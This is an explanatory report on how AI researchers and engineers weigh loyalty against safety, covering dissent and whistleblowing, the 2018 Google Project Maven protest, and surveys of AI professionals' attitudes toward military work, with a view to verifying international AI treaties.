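# How AI workers weigh safety against loyalty: defense work, dissent and disclosure

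## What dissent and disclosure mean, and why treaty designers care about them

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), much as arms control treaties limit weapons. Any such agreement would have to deal with the risk that a member state runs a secret program in breach of it. Some of that program's researchers and engineers would know what they were building, and some would also know that their government had promised not to build it.

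Treaty verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply, and several proposals rely on insiders to report violations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list whistleblower programs as one of six verification methods, alongside technical ones such as monitoring devices attached to AI chips. They rate these programs as fairly simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices". Nobody has yet observed an AI worker who was an accomplice to a treaty violation, so the evidence about loyalty has to come from what workers have signed, refused, quit over or leaked when they had less to lose.

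Dissent means openly disagreeing with an employer's or government's decision, inside or outside the organization, without revealing secrets. Disclosure means giving non-public information to someone whom neither the employer nor the state has authorized to have it, or to a body legally allowed to receive it. Whistleblowing is disclosure by an insider who intends to expose or stop wrongdoing or danger.

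### The steps of dissent

The steps below are ordered roughly by how much the person taking them stands to lose, starting with the least. The rules and penalties are those of the United States, except in the last row, where they vary widely by country.

| Step | Who may suffer | Rule broken | Usual penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | The objector, in standing with managers | None | None formally; perhaps a slower career | An engineer writes to her manager that a system is not ready for release |
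| Signed petition | The company, in reputation and contracts | Usually none | Usually none for signers; organizers risk more | Google employees' 2018 letter against Project Maven, a program of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) |
| Refusal of a piece of work | Colleagues who must take it over | The duty to do assigned work | Reassignment, a poor review or dismissal | A programmer declines to write targeting software and asks for another team |
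| Resignation in protest | The person who leaves; the team, which loses a critic | None, unless public criticism breaks a contract | Lost salary and unvested shares | Jack Poulson, a research scientist, left Google in 2018 over a censored search engine for China |
| Disclosure of confidential company information | The company, sometimes its customers and staff | Employment contract, trade secret law | Dismissal, a lawsuit | Frances Haugen gave internal Facebook documents to a regulator and the press in 2021 |
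| Disclosure of classified information | Government operations and people who depend on their secrecy | State secrecy law | Loss of clearance, prison | Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, sent a secret report to a news site in 2017 and received a sentence of more than five years |
| Disclosure to a foreign or international body | The state, in security and standing; the discloser's family | Secrecy, espionage or treason law | Long imprisonment, in some countries death; exile for those who escape | Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet biologist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a secret germ-weapons program |

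The order is not strict, because risk also depends on the worker's position. A famous researcher may risk little by resigning because rival companies want to hire her, while a junior colleague on a work visa may risk more by complaining to a manager. Risk also depends on how many people act together. A company can hardly dismiss several thousand people for signing a letter, but a refusal or a leak usually exposes one person. The risk rises most sharply when classified information is involved, because the worker then risks prosecution as well as punishment by the employer.

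Some disclosures are lawful. US securities law protects employees who report suspected violations to the regulator, which is one of the routes Haugen took. In the 2024 "right to warn" letter, current and former employees of AI companies asked for protected ways to raise risks that existing law may not cover. For classified matters, US law provides routes to inspectors general and to the intelligence committees of Congress. These routes suit complaints about officials who broke the government's own rules, but are much less useful for a covert program the government itself ordered, because the complaint would go back to the people who gave the order (unless they had also hidden the program from the legislature). A treaty body would be outside the state, so an insider who wrote to it would be taking the last step in the table unless national law had made that step legal.

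### How classified work differs from company work

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Contracts and company rules already require their employees to keep secrets, and a breach normally leads to dismissal or a civil suit. Classified work adds further barriers to disclosure.

- **Clearance.** Investigators look into a candidate's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts before the government grants access to secrets. The holder signs a non-disclosure agreement that outlasts the job.
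- **Need-to-know.** A clearance does not open every file. Staff see only what their own task requires, and two people in the same building may know nothing of each other's work.
- **Isolated networks.** Classified computers have no connection to the public internet, and staff often work in guarded rooms where they may not bring a phone. Administrators can log who opened which document.
- **Prosecution.** Under the US Espionage Act a person who discloses national defense information without authority can face ten years in prison on each count. Passing it to a foreign government to that government's advantage can bring a life sentence. The Act provides no defense that the disclosure served the public.

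These barriers hinder even workers who are willing to dissent. Workers cannot organize a petition unless they can talk to one another about what they object to. An engineer on a covert program might know that a very large training run was under way but not know its purpose or whether the government had declared it to a treaty body, so she could suspect a violation without being able to show one.

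The barriers can also keep a company's engineers from ever seeing how a military customer uses their model on its own networks. The dispute over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021, gives some idea of how hard it is to know how a technology is used, even without full military secrecy. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), hundreds of workers signed letters or joined demonstrations, alleging that the technology aided military occupation, while the companies said the service was not for military workloads. The dispute was still unresolved as of 2024.

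### Exit, voice and loyalty

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways that members of a firm, party or state can respond when it is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to repair it, which he called voice. Leaders can learn from exit that something is wrong, but they learn what it is from voice. On the list above, internal objection, petition and refusal are forms of voice, and resignation in protest combines exit with voice. Disclosure is voice directed at outsiders by an insider who hopes they can apply pressure that he cannot.

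Hirschman argued that people complain less when it is easier to leave. In his example, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children from a declining public school to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have said exactly what was wrong with it. An AI company or a secret program could lose its critics in the same way. If the most worried researchers leave early, those who remain are on average more comfortable with the work, and there are fewer likely witnesses.

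Loyalty can delay exit and strengthen voice. A loyal member finds it painful to leave and hopes to put things right, so she stays longer than an indifferent one would and uses the time to argue. The leadership also has some reason to listen to her, because her departure would be a serious loss.

Scholars of employment have questioned how far this applies to the workplace. Managers often see complaints as disloyalty, so a loyal employee may keep quiet. Some researchers have added another category to the scheme for people who see the problem, stay, and do nothing. These silent insiders are a difficult case for a treaty body because they know about the problem but nothing in their conduct identifies them.

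Exile also complicates the scheme. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go abroad because this removed their criticism too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes asylum guarantees for whistleblowers for the opposite reason, so that insiders can leave and speak.

### Loyalty to whom

An AI worker has several loyalties, and they can conflict. Loyalty to colleagues is personal, because friends may lose their jobs after a disclosure or, in classified work, face investigation. Loyalty to the company may rest on its mission, on owning shares in it, or on a belief that a rival would build the same system less carefully. Loyalty to country includes patriotism, obedience to law, and often the fear that another state will get ahead. A treaty designer hopes that loyalty to humanity at large will prevail.

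In a covert national program, loyalty to colleagues and company will usually discourage workers from speaking out. Loyalty to country probably will too, though a patriot could conclude that the program endangers her country by provoking a race, or dishonors it by breaking its commitments. The 2018 objectors at Google had an easier position because they could oppose a government contract and still believe they were holding the company to its own values.

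There is some evidence that such attachments affect conduct. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analyzed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of these, 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the past year. In that group, 1,764 had reported it to someone able to act and 1,312 had not. The odds of reporting were 1.32 times as high with each one-point rise in concern for people beyond the organization, and a little over a tenth lower with each one-point rise in loyalty. Employees who doubted the proof or seriousness of the wrongdoing were also less likely to report it, which bears directly on need-to-know.

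The effect of concern for others held when the researchers accounted for how often the wrongdoing occurred and what it cost, but the effect of loyalty became marginal. The loyalty measure also combined worries about coworkers with worries about the agency's reputation, and it left out loyalty to country. Most of the cases concerned waste, which is very different from breaching a treaty.

Where people report matters as much as how many do, because a treaty body would need them to go outside their organization and their country. Dungan and colleagues count a report to one's own supervisor as whistleblowing, which is normal in this research, and 1,405 of the 1,764 people who reported went no further than their own agency. Only 359 reported to someone outside it, such as law enforcement, a union representative, a member of Congress or the press, and 272 of those had also reported internally.

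### Two objections that are often merged

Some AI workers object to military use and do not want their work to help select targets, guide weapons or watch a population under occupation. Others fear that developers will build systems more capable than people and lose control of them, whoever the customer is. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* covers both kinds of protest. The first includes the protests over Maven and Nimbus, and the second includes the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and an activist's hunger strike against Anthropic.

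A person may hold either objection without the other. An engineer who refuses to work on drones may regard human extinction from AI as science fiction. A safety researcher who takes extinction seriously may still want her own country's armed forces to have the best AI available, because she trusts its rivals less. Fear of AI also doesn't reliably keep people from building it. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and also founded an AI company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that he has indicated he takes part because the race would go on without him. Many others evidently work in the field while believing that AI could lead to disaster. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome,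 such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

The distinction determines who would see a violation as wrong. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would prohibit some research and any training run above a set amount of computation, whether or not the military used the result. An insider who objects only to weapons might see no reason to report a hidden civilian laboratory that trained a prohibited model. If an agreement instead limited military uses, an insider who worried only about loss of control might not object to a breach involving a modest targeting system.

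The two objections may also grow or weaken independently. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some non-peer-reviewed evidence that large AI companies were taking on more military work with less resistance from staff. That assessment predates the contract disputes of 2026. It also concerns military work, so it is little guide to how many of the same employees fear advanced AI.

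### What people say they would do, and what they do

Stated willingness is what people say in a survey that they would do, and revealed willingness is what they did when they had something to lose. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange, 2012), a study at VU University in Amsterdam, found that the gap between the two can be very large.

An experimenter told each of 149 students that he planned to repeat a study of total isolation. He said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, and that he had ignored two who asked him to stop. He then asked the student to write an enthusiastic message to persuade friends to take part, without mentioning the harm. The student could report him anonymously to a university research committee, using forms in the next room. The researchers described the same scene to a separate group of 138 students and asked what they would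 do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Actual behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report to the committee | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Of the 14 students who reported the experimenter, nine had first written the message he wanted. The researchers found no significant personality differences between those who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported, which suggests that a treaty body could not easily identify future informants by personality.

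The percentages should not be applied to AI workers. The participants were students who had a few minutes to think, an official present in the building, and no job or liberty at risk. An insider in a secret program would have months to reflect and a far graver matter to report, but also far more to lose. The warning about surveys does apply, and other research supports it. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* cites a meta-analysis, a pooled study of earlier results, which found that the factors researchers use to predict whistleblowing were more strongly related to people's intention to report than to whether they actually reported.

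For example, the federal employees who were more afraid of reprisal said they were less likely to report wrongdoing, yet fear of reprisal did not significantly predict who had actually reported it. People may also misjudge their own motives. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a second study by the same researchers, in which 150 participants expected organizational factors to matter much more than those factors actually did and poorly predicted how much loyalty and concern for others mattered.

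Past conduct is better evidence of what someone will do than a survey answer, but only for acts of similar risk. An employee who signs a petition with thousands of colleagues has shown that she will take a small risk as part of a group. We still know almost as little as before about whether she would take a classified document to a foreign inspector, alone and facing prison.

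## Google and Project Maven, 2018

In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees asked the company to give up a Pentagon contract, and within two months executives announced that they would let it lapse. Employees gave reporters so much information about the dispute that outsiders can follow it almost week by week. The dispute also provides a first measure of how many workers at a large AI company will sign a letter of objection and how many will quit over the same issue.

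### What Maven did and what Google supplied

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017. The armed forces had about 1,100 drones, which recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Work's team wanted machine vision software to mark vehicles, buildings and people in the footage first, so that analysts could go straight to whatever looked important. Conger and Cameron report in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the initial goal was to detect objects in up to 38 categories, and that the Pentagon could also use the system to follow individuals as they came and went.

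The software helped people look for targets, though according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, it did not select them or order strikes. Analysts were using Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State little more than six months after its launch, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018).

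Google joined Maven in September 2017. Its spokesperson later said it was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, to recognize objects in unclassified data. Google's engineers also worked closely with the military. According to an internal timeline that reached the press in May 2018, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, met 50 members of Google's project team in October 2017. A week later, Google Cloud staff visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the product. Those analysts were due to begin testing in June 2018, so the tools used against the Islamic State in late 2017 may well have come from other suppliers.

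Military work was a departure for Google. According to BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*, Google bought several robotics companies and then pulled one of them out of a Pentagon competition. It also cut some of the defense contracts of Skybox, a satellite startup it had bought. An engineer who joined in those years could reasonably have believed the company avoided military contracts.

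### How the staff and the public found out

The Pentagon never hid Maven. Gray (2018) notes in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that more than 100 companies attended an industry event about it in October 2017. Google, however, concealed its own part in the project. It took the work through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, on terms that required both sides to agree to any press release.

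Google's executives discussed the project's secrecy in emails in September 2017. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if journalists wrote that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Aileen Black, of the defense sales team, warned that the news would get out eventually and asked whether it would be better for Google to release it on its own terms, which the company never did.

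These emails became public only on 31 May 2018, in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), so the first reports did not draw on them. Most employees outside the cloud division did not know about the contract until February 2018, five months after Google had signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Late that month someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list, and an angry discussion spread through the company. Several insiders described the discussion to Conger and Cameron, asking for anonymity because Google had not authorized them to talk. Conger and Cameron published the first report on the technology site Gizmodo on 6 March, and The Intercept published its account of the ECS arrangement the same day.

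The disclosure therefore had two steps. One person told colleagues, at little apparent risk, and then a few of the many who had read the message told the press. In a classified program, need-to-know rules would make even telling colleagues dangerous, so anyone who wanted to warn others would have to go to outsiders without first finding out whether anyone agreed.

### From the letter to the announcement

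In March, Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, defended the contract to employees. She assured them that the technology would not operate or fly drones, that it would not be used to launch weapons, and that the contract was worth only $9 million. Managers promised an update within a few weeks on a policy for the ethical use of machine learning, but none had appeared by mid-May.

The employees' letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, became public on 4 April. By then more than 3,100 people had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, New York Times, 2018). They demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and draft, publicize and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant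 to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the letter's full text.

The signers wrote that Greene's assurances excluded a few direct uses, but that the military could easily use the technology for those tasks too once it had it. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit, and reminded Pichai of the company's old motto, "don't be evil".

The protest spread beyond Google that month, when the Tech Workers Coalition, a labor group, launched a petition asking other large companies, including IBM and Amazon, to refuse to work with the Pentagon.

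In mid-May Gizmodo reported that the internal petition had nearly 4,000 signatures and that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. Many of them had written down their reasons, which colleagues gathered in an internal document. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that might lead to killing. Others complained that executives had stopped listening, and some cited matters unrelated to Maven, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined in 2011 and left in April, told Bloomberg that management had not communicated clearly about the contract or how the military was using Google's software.

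Academics published a supporting letter in the same month. More than 90 had signed it when it came out, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and the number passed 700 by 1 June. The Software Ethics Casebook, a teaching resource, puts the later total above 1,000. Casilli's (2018) *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* reproduces the text. Like the employees, the academics wanted Google to end the contract and renounce military technology. They also asked it not to allow the personal data it held to be used in military operations, and to support an international ban on autonomous weapons.

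The emails that The Intercept published on 31 May contradicted what Greene had told the staff about the contract's value. Black had written that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months and that the budget was expected to grow to $250 million a year. On the morning of Friday 1 June, Greene told her division at its weekly meeting that Google would not seek another contract when this one expired. The Intercept reported that work would continue until March 2019.

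Pichai published Google's AI principles on 7 June. In them, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It also said in them that it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The employees had asked for a promise never to build "warfare technology", which could cover much more than weapons. A version of Google's *AI Principles* that lists the excluded uses also says that the list "may evolve".

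### The share who signed and the share who resigned

Alphabet (2018), Google's parent company, reported 85,050 employees on 31 March 2018. The shares below follow from that figure by arithmetic.

| Act | Number of people | Share of 85,050 | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the letter by early April | 3,100 | 3.6% | 27 |
| Signed the letter by mid-May | 4,000 | 4.7% | 21 |
| Resigned in protest | 12 | 0.014% | 7,100 |

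There was about one resignation for every 330 signatures. Alphabet's total includes businesses other than Google, so the true shares of Google's own staff who signed or resigned were slightly higher. In June, Bloomberg counted over 4,000 signers, roughly 5 percent of full-time employees. A post on the Nexa (2018) mailing list, linking to the magazine Jacobin, gives higher figures of nearly 5,000 signers and "dozens" of resignations. Five thousand signers would be 5.9 percent of Alphabet's total, and three dozen resignations would be about 0.04 percent, so far more employees signed than resigned on either count.

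The signature rate is a poor estimate of how many employees opposed the contract. Some of the 95 percent who didn't sign may have opposed it but disliked the second demand, feared for their careers or never got round to signing. The rate also covers all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and administrators. It could have been much higher among AI specialists, since many of Google's top AI researchers in particular saw the contract as a first step toward advanced weapons, according to *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018). Nobody seems to have published a count for that group.

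The resignation rate is a clearer measure of employees' willingness to make a personal sacrifice, although the size of that sacrifice varied. An experienced Google engineer in 2018 could expect other job offers. The rate is also hard to interpret because several of those who left had lost confidence in management for reasons beyond drones.

### The Group of Nine

Nine engineers in Google's cloud division went further than signing, though they kept their jobs. Earlier in 2018 their superiors had asked for a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Cloud providers ordinarily keep many customers' data on shared machines, but national security agencies want hardware that holds only their own. Amazon and Microsoft already had air-gapped government clouds. Without one, Google might struggle to win parts of the Joint Enterprise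 Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years.

The nine engineers refused to build the feature. Four current and former employees told Bloomberg that the engineers did not think Google should use its technology to help the government wage war. Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, heard their objections and, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, said that Google would postpone the feature. Another source said only that the group had managed to reduce the feature's scope. Colleagues began to call the engineers the Group of Nine and treated them as heroes. Bloomberg's sources described their refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests that followed.

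By Google's account, Maven involved unclassified data. The nine engineers refused to build something that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts in general, so their objection extended to secret work. Management could also identify each member of such a small group, so refusing took more nerve than being one name among 4,000. Bloomberg does not say how many engineers Google had asked, so the share who refused is unknown.

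The employees' leverage was limited, however, because the feature was not very difficult to build and Google could easily have assigned it to others. As of June, Bloomberg could not establish whether the company had dropped the plan or still intended to build the feature over their objections.

Early refusal, like early resignation, can also leave fewer likely witnesses to a secret program, because engineers who refuse to help a company enter classified work are unlikely to be on the classified projects that follow.

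### The case for the contract

Google's main defense was that the work was "non-offensive". The software flagged images for a human analyst to review, and in April the company added that the aim was to save lives and spare people very tedious work. The description was accurate for the software itself, which fired nothing, but it left out the military operation the software was part of. As Wakabayashi and Shane pointed out, some drone operators rely on this sort of analysis to identify the people they will kill.

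Google also argued that TensorFlow was open-source, so the military could use it whether or not the company took part. This weakens the claim that withdrawal would deprive the Pentagon of anything. But the Pentagon was paying Google millions of dollars, and a team of 50 was adapting the product to the analysts' needs. The Pentagon presumably lacked the engineering labor to do this itself, and Google's employees could withhold theirs.

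Pentagon officials made a broader version of the argument. Chris Lynch, who ran the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon office that recruits technical experts, said AI would be used in warfare whatever Google did. If the best engineers stayed away, he argued, less capable people would build a worse product, and its mistakes could endanger soldiers. The employees had partly anticipated this when they wrote to Pichai that Google could not outsource moral responsibility for its technologies. An engineer who accepts Lynch's prediction still has to decide whether it obliges her to do the work.

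Other officials called Google "unpatriotic". In November 2018 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he had a hard time with companies that sought business in China but declined to work for the US military. He said that sharing intellectual property in China meant sharing it with the Chinese military. Google had been experimenting with a censored search engine for China, although Pichai told Congress in December that it had no plans to launch one there. The employees had based their letter on the company's values and its users' trust, and they did not directly answer Dunford's charge of disloyalty to the country.

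Some employees supported the contract. Greene and others held several sessions where speakers argued for and against Maven, and the project team continued its work. Reporters wrote far less about the supporters than about the objectors, and no source gives the number of supporters.

### Did the protest stop the project?

The usual reading is that the employees won. In *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), written for the Arms Control Association, Castelino calls the decision a response to internal protest. There is good evidence for this as far as Google's own part is concerned. Wakabayashi and Shane wrote that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. According to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), Greene told her staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the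 backlash had been terrible for the company. The backlash could include bad press as well as the petition, but the press coverage depended heavily on what employees had told reporters, so the two causes are hard to separate.

It helped that the contract was worth little to Google. The $15 million it expected over 18 months was about one two-thousandth of Alphabet's revenue in the first quarter of 2018. Even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2 percent of annual revenue at that rate. Google moved more slowly on the cloud contracts that might have followed, which were worth more. On 1 June it made no promise to refuse other military AI work, and it kept pursuing Pentagon cloud contracts. In October it withdrew from the JEDI competition. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, a spokesperson said that Google could not be sure the work would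 fit its AI principles and that it lacked the required clearances for classified work. The first reason suggests that the protest had some lasting effect, though the missing clearances would have been an obstacle anyway.

Maven continued after Google's announcement. Google kept working on it until the contract ended, so the Pentagon did not have to switch the software off in June 2018. More than a dozen large defense firms approached the Pentagon and offered to take over the work, and other contractors, notably the data company Palantir, kept the program going.

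The protest affected the Pentagon in other ways. A memo sent to about 50 officials on 28 June included an admission that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". Officials gave a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center an initial focus on humanitarian missions and asked an advisory board of technology experts to draw up ethical principles. They also put aside, at least for a time, a plan to tell military engineers more clearly that existing policy did not ban autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon made these concessions to people whose skills it wanted, but it still intended to use AI in weapons.

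Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed from its principles the promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. A blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and quoted in the newsletter Memorandum, cited global competition for leadership in AI in a more complex geopolitical landscape. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Employees had asked Google to publish and enforce a policy, but the company could change the one it published without their agreement.

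### What the protesters revealed

Nearly everything employees gave to reporters concerned Google's business. They disclosed that the contract existed, what it might earn, how executives discussed the publicity and what Greene said in meetings. The internal timeline, which described the visit to Beale and gave the planned date for testing, came closest to military matters. As far as anyone has reported, none of this was classified.

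That is weak evidence of restraint, because most of these employees probably had no classified facts to leak. Maven was partly classified, but Google said it was working with unclassified data, and in 2018 it had no cloud product for holding secret information. The employees who leaked broke company rules and risked dismissal over a military contract, in a company where thousands of colleagues openly shared their view. It is unknown whether they would have leaked if they had faced prosecution under the Espionage Act.

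The leaks also changed how management treated staff. On 8 June Greene admitted in an internal email that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She wrote that in the past she would have corrected it sooner, but had held back because the correction would leak and start another round of press coverage. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said in 2026 that Google later cracked down on internal communication, shutting its internal social network and many mailing lists like those through which employees had first heard about Maven.

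## Surveys of AI professionals on defense work

The Maven protest showed how many Google employees would sign a letter or resign over a military contract, but much less about the roughly 95 percent who did neither, and nothing about engineers at other companies. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups of researchers surveyed AI specialists and software engineers about defense work, partly to find out whether the protesters were typical. In the two surveys that covered weapons able to kill without human supervision, more than 70 percent of respondents objected to them. But many were comfortable with other military uses of AI, and some were eager to help.

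All three surveys measured opinion before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, both in 2022. Anthropic, one of the frontier labs whose staff matter most today, was founded only in 2021.

### Who answered, and when

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed people with AI skills at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) reported the results in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* The title combines one respondent's best reason for taking a Pentagon contract with another's best reason for refusing one. RAND, a research institute that does much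 of its work for the US government, ran the largest of the three surveys and published it as *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Aiken and colleagues (CSET) | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September to October 2019 | March to May 2020 | December 2020 to April 2021 |
| People invited | 3,030 | About 4,000 | About 107,000 |
| Replies | 524 | 160 | 1,178 |
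| Response rate | 17% | 4% | 1.1% |
| Who they were | Conference authors worldwide, 80% of them working in academia | AI-skilled staff of US companies, 62% of them at firms with over 10,000 employees | Engineers at large software firms and defense contractors, and graduates of top computer science departments |

RAND's response rate comes from CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, a later comparison of the two American surveys, and the number of invitations is calculated from that rate. The comparison also lists 164 replies, a 1.4 percent response rate and a 2019 date for CSET's own survey, which conflict with the original report. The table uses the figures from the original report, which describes the fieldwork in detail.

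The three research teams recruited people differently. Zhang and colleagues offered respondents a one-in-ten chance of winning a $250 gift card. Aiken and colleagues found people through their LinkedIn profiles and emailed them in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They used several versions of the questionnaire, so between 42 and 140 people answered each question.

RAND's researchers set out to explain the protests. Ryseff's recruitment plan for the study cites the rise in employee activism and Google's withdrawal from Maven and the JEDI cloud competition. It aims for 500 completed surveys each from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Two Pentagon offices, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, paid for the work, according to the study's data safeguarding plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*.

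### What people would and would not work on

CSET's most general question was whether respondents felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative (the total is 101 because of rounding). Few felt strongly either way. People who had worked on Pentagon projects, or who trusted the US government more, tended to be more positive. Respondents on the East and West Coasts did not differ significantly, which is some evidence against the common view that Silicon Valley is hostile to defense work.

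Aiken and colleagues then asked for the most convincing reason to do such work. About 65 percent of those who answered in their own words mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40 percent mentioned research and funding. When given a list instead, respondents most often chose interesting problems. Aiken told Axios, in *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), that the biggest draw was cutting-edge research on complex problems.

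The main reason respondents gave against defense work was harm, which 59 percent mentioned in their own words. When choosing from a list of downsides, they most often picked discomfort with how the Pentagon might use their work. Those who already felt positive about defense work worried more about underfunded projects and security clearances.

The two sides would also respond to different arguments. Of the positive respondents, 40 percent said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to help, compared with 9 percent of the negative ones. Of the negative respondents, 45 percent would be more willing if the project were administrative or had no combat use, compared with 25 percent of the positive ones. A government recruiting for a covert program would probably point to a foreign threat, and on this evidence that argument would mostly persuade people already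 inclined to join.

RAND's researchers asked people how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI. The uses differed in how lethal and destructive they were, how far the operator was from the battlefield and how much control a human kept. The trade publication Executive Gov (2022) reported that at least a third of respondents at three large software companies, presumably the three in Ryseff's plan, were uncomfortable with lethal uses. CSET puts discomfort with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised at 71 percent. AI that recommended lethal force but left the decision to a person also caused significant concern. But respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with AI that audited accounts, organized supplies, helped after natural disasters or intercepted unmanned weapons.

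This discomfort did not come from pacifism or indifference to national defense. More than three quarters of respondents in each group RAND surveyed saw Russia and China as serious threats, and nearly 90 percent thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. These answers do not fit the charge of disloyalty that officials made during the Maven dispute. But Silicon Valley respondents had much weaker personal ties to the armed forces. According to Executive Gov, less than 2 percent of them had served, compared with almost 20 percent of the defense contractors' engineers.

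Zhang and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on three applications. Each respondent saw two of the three, chosen at random. Mean scores are on a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support).

| Application | Strongly opposed | Mean score | Opponents who would do nothing if their own organization took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
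| Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets once a person has activated them | 58% | −1.3 | Under 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 | 4% |
| Logistics software for the military | 6% | 0.5 | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents about Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract, which 59 percent supported and 9 percent opposed. Maven's software only marked objects for human analysts, so evidently many researchers were uneasy about more than autonomous weapons. The question mentioned the employees' ethical concerns but not the Pentagon's case, which may have raised support.

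### Five hypothetical contracts

General attitudes toward defense work can be hard to interpret, because one person may hear "Pentagon project" and think of drones while another thinks of hurricane forecasts. Aiken and colleagues therefore included an experiment in their survey, in which they randomly assigned participants to read about one of five contracts that their own company was considering bidding on.

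Two of the contracts used machine learning to predict extreme weather, one for disaster relief in the United States and the other for relief around the world with US allies. Two more used augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, one for American combat efforts and the other for global security with allies. The fifth would improve the Pentagon's back-office operations. Participants said how willing they would be to work on the project and then chose what, if anything, they would do if their employer bid for it.

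| Contract | People in the group | Very or somewhat willing | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disaster relief | 21 | 86% | 18 |
| Global disaster relief | 26 | 81% | 21 |
| US battlefield headsets | 19 | 42% | 8 |
| Back-office work and global battlefield headsets, together | 52 | About 55% | 28 or 29 |

The final row is an estimate, calculated by subtraction from the overall result that 64 percent of participants were willing. Average willingness was significantly higher for disaster relief than for the battlefield, and also higher than for back-office work. It did not differ significantly between the American and global versions of a project.

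Participants read a randomly assigned description, so existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, a headset for soldiers and a weather forecast differ as technical problems as well as in purpose, and some participants may have found one more interesting.

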